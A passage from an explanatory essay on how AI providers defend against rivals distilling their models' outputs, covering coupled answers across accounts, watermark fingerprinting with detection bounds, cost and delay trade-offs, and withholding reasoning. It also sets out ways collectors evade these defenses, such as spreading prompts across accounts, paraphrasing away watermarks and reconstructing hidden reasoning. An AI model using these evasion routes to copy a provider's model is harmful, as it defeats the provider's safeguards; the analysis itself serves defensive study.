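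Diao and colleagues had a very large model, Qwen3.5-397B, answer ten wordings of each training problem. Prompts in the same bucket shared random numbers with probability 0.7, to allow for bucketing mistakes.

| Benchmark and student | Before training | Independent answers | Coupled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6 | 73.4 | 62.7 |
| GSM8K, DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7 | 73.2 | 60.1 |
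| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5 | 28.2 | 22.5 |
| MATH, DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2 | 32.7 | 27.6 |
| HumanEval, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7 | 72.0 | 65.2 |

The students kept between 56 and 81 percent of what they would have gained. The paper's text gives smaller gains on GSM8K, but these don't match its own accuracy figures. The comparison doesn't include a student trained on one answer per problem, so it doesn't show whether the coupled answers were merely redundant or did some harm.

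In the image experiments, the defense's effect depended on nearly complete coupling. Diao and colleagues scored the student's pictures by their statistical distance from real ones, so a lower score is better. The score was 8.5 without the defense and 29.8 with full coupling and perfect bucketing, but only 9.2 when they set both to 0.7.

Using ten wordings of every problem also favors the defense unusually strongly. Jiang's attacker asked each question once, and a collector whose prompts all differ would rarely send two to the same bucket. A collector could also get around the defense by sending similar prompts from the same account, since coupling acts only between accounts. Diao and colleagues say a collector could do this after working out the secret buckets. Rough sorting by subject might be enough, with one account for geometry and another for probability, though a provider might notice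 accounts used for such a narrow range of prompts.

None of this conflicts with the some-signal claim, since each answer teaches a student as much as it ever did.

### Marking the text

A provider can also leave its outputs usable for training and try to prove later that someone trained on them. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) builds on an existing watermark that divides the vocabulary in two before each token. A secret key and the two preceding tokens determine which half is "green", and the teacher slightly favors green tokens. A student trained on enough of this text learns the same preference.

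The older watermark raises the score of every green token by the same amount, including words that would read oddly. Xu and colleagues instead ask which tokens would do most to increase a student's preference for green ones. Using a proxy student and some simplifying assumptions, they derive the adjustment

$$\Delta_t = q_t\,\big(\mathbb{1}[t \in S] - L\big)$$

*S* is the set of green tokens, *q_t* is the proxy's probability for token *t*, and *L* is the proxy's total probability for *S*. The bracketed indicator is 1 for a green token and 0 otherwise. If *L* is 0.5, a green token with a probability of 0.4 gets an adjustment of 0.2, and one with a probability of 0.001 gets 0.0005. The method therefore acts mostly on tokens that were already likely.

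To test a suspect model, the provider gives it *n* passages and measures *g*, the average probability that its next token is green. A model that never saw the marked text should score about one half. The chance of a score as high as *g* without such training is at most

$$p = e^{-2n(g-1/2)^2}$$

With 10,000 passages, a score of 0.51 gives a bound of 14 percent, which is weak evidence, while 0.52 gives 0.03 percent. The provider doesn't need the suspect model's weights, because it can sample one token after each passage and count the green ones.

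In the most realistic test, the student came from a different model family than the proxy, and the researchers could see only the student's outputs. They trained 100 students on marked text and 100 on unmarked text. Their method identified 55 percent of the first group without flagging any of the second, compared with 24 percent for the older watermark. With no false positives in 100 trials, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. That is too high for a serious accusation, so a provider would also have to rely on the mathematical bound.

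The mark lowers the teacher's accuracy. At these settings the teacher scored 67 percent on GSM8K, while the same model scored 87 percent without a defense in Allouah and colleagues' tests, which used somewhat different settings. Weaker marks preserve more accuracy but are harder to detect. Xu and colleagues suggest marking only responses to suspicious accounts, but the evidence weakens as the marked share of a student's training data falls. A rival could also have its own model reword the text, replacing many of the marked word choices. Xu and colleagues did not test this.

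Fingerprinting leaves the outputs usable as training data. Its value depends on what the provider can do after detecting a copy, such as closing accounts or suing. The provider may be able to do very little if the copier is abroad or has already released its model.

### Added cost and delay

If the some-signal claim is true, no defense of a useful service can reduce leakage to nothing. A provider may still benefit from reducing it. Let *r* be the break-even ratio, *b* the value to the provider of taking one point from a rival, and *c* the cost of taking one point from all its customers. The defense pays if

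$$r\,b > c$$

A break-even ratio of 1 is the right threshold only if *b* and *c* are equal. For a provider that competes on quality, *c* may be much larger, because the defense harms every customer every day, while the rival may never appear. A ratio of 1.3 would then be far too low. This favors applying defenses only to suspected collectors, as Ngo and Chattopadhyay propose, because doing so reduces *c* to the harm to customers the provider wrongly suspects.

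The benefit of altering outputs also depends on what the rival wants. Jiang writes that a few thousand queries, costing tens of dollars, can be enough to replicate a model's capabilities. A defense that requires ten times as many queries would raise the cost to hundreds of dollars, which would be unlikely to deter a company. Ten times the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported would be a substantial expense and much harder to hide.

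*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* separates the number of queries an attacker can make from the number of different prompts it has. An attacker who repeats a prompt pays only for another response, whereas good new prompts are expensive to produce. So a defense that an attacker can beat by repeating prompts adds less to the cost of collecting training data than one that forces the attacker to find new prompts.

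Some defenses add almost no protection. The same paper reports that deleting repeated passages from the outputs of antidistillation sampling noticeably raised the student's accuracy, with no extra queries and no knowledge of the defense. A change of style may take more effort to undo. Ngo and Chattopadhyay found that DIPPER, an older paraphrasing model, didn't restore the performance students lost when trained on outputs with altered styles, so a rival would need at least a stronger rewriter.

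Delay helps a provider somewhat because a finished copy competes with whatever the provider is selling by then. Under Diao and colleagues' defense, a collector can either send more requests from each account, which makes the collector easier to spot, or take longer. In their simple case without prompts, a collector with 50 accounts would need 50 times as long to gather the same number of different outputs, so two days would become more than three months. Real prompts would shorten that considerably. A delay of a few months could protect a provider that replaces its models often, but it does much less to protect against the copying of a dangerous skill, which stays dangerous after a better model appears.

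The delay may also disappear later in training. Javaheri and colleagues distilled a small model from traces that antidistillation sampling had poisoned at three strengths, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. According to their paper's title, distillation defenses "easily break" after this step. A rival that already plans to use reinforcement learning would then need little extra time or money. None of these studies measures the delay in days or dollars, so a provider has to guess at both sides of the inequality.

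A weak defense can also do harm if people trust it. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* warns that executives, lawyers and regulators may believe a defense works because it passed an easy test, and neglect better ones. Such defenses are already in use. The paper cites a leak of the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The leak exposed one measure that silently adds fake tool definitions to the model's instructions and another that summarizes the model's reasoning between tool calls.

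### What a provider can leave out

Withholding an explanation does the least harm when a customer can use or check the answer without it, as with a translated menu. For hard math problems, Ren and colleagues' results support showing a tidy solution without the full reasoning trace.

Rivals may be able to fill in part of the reasoning that a provider hides. Allouah and colleagues cite Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), who train a separate model to reconstruct detailed reasoning from the summaries and answers that a provider shows, then train a student model on the reconstructions. A reconstruction can be useful without matching the teacher's real reasoning, because students learn a lot even from flawed traces.

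A provider could show explanations only on request, so that customers who don't want them lose nothing. But a collector would always request them, so the provider would also have to limit the number of explanations per account. A pupil with twenty problems might never reach a limit that would stop a collector who needs 20,000 explanations. The collector could respond by opening more accounts, so the limit's effectiveness would depend on how well the provider can detect that the accounts belong to the same collector.

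A provider can leave out less when the output is code, because the program itself contains the method. The provider could run the program on its own servers and return only the result. That would suit someone who needs one mileage total, but not a company that wants software to keep and change.

Tool use exposes even more, since a provider can't hide commands that run on the customer's computer. Customers also need a record of those commands to see what the model did to their files, so obscuring that record would make the product less safe.

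Coupling and fingerprinting don't depend on leaving anything out, so they remain possible for code. Coupling cut the student's gain on HumanEval from 15.3 to 8.5 points, and Xu and colleagues' mark was easier to detect than the older watermark in short Python programs of equal quality. Both methods need some freedom in how the model writes its output. A program allows this in its variable names and structure, but a command to open a particular file allows less freedom because it has to name that file.
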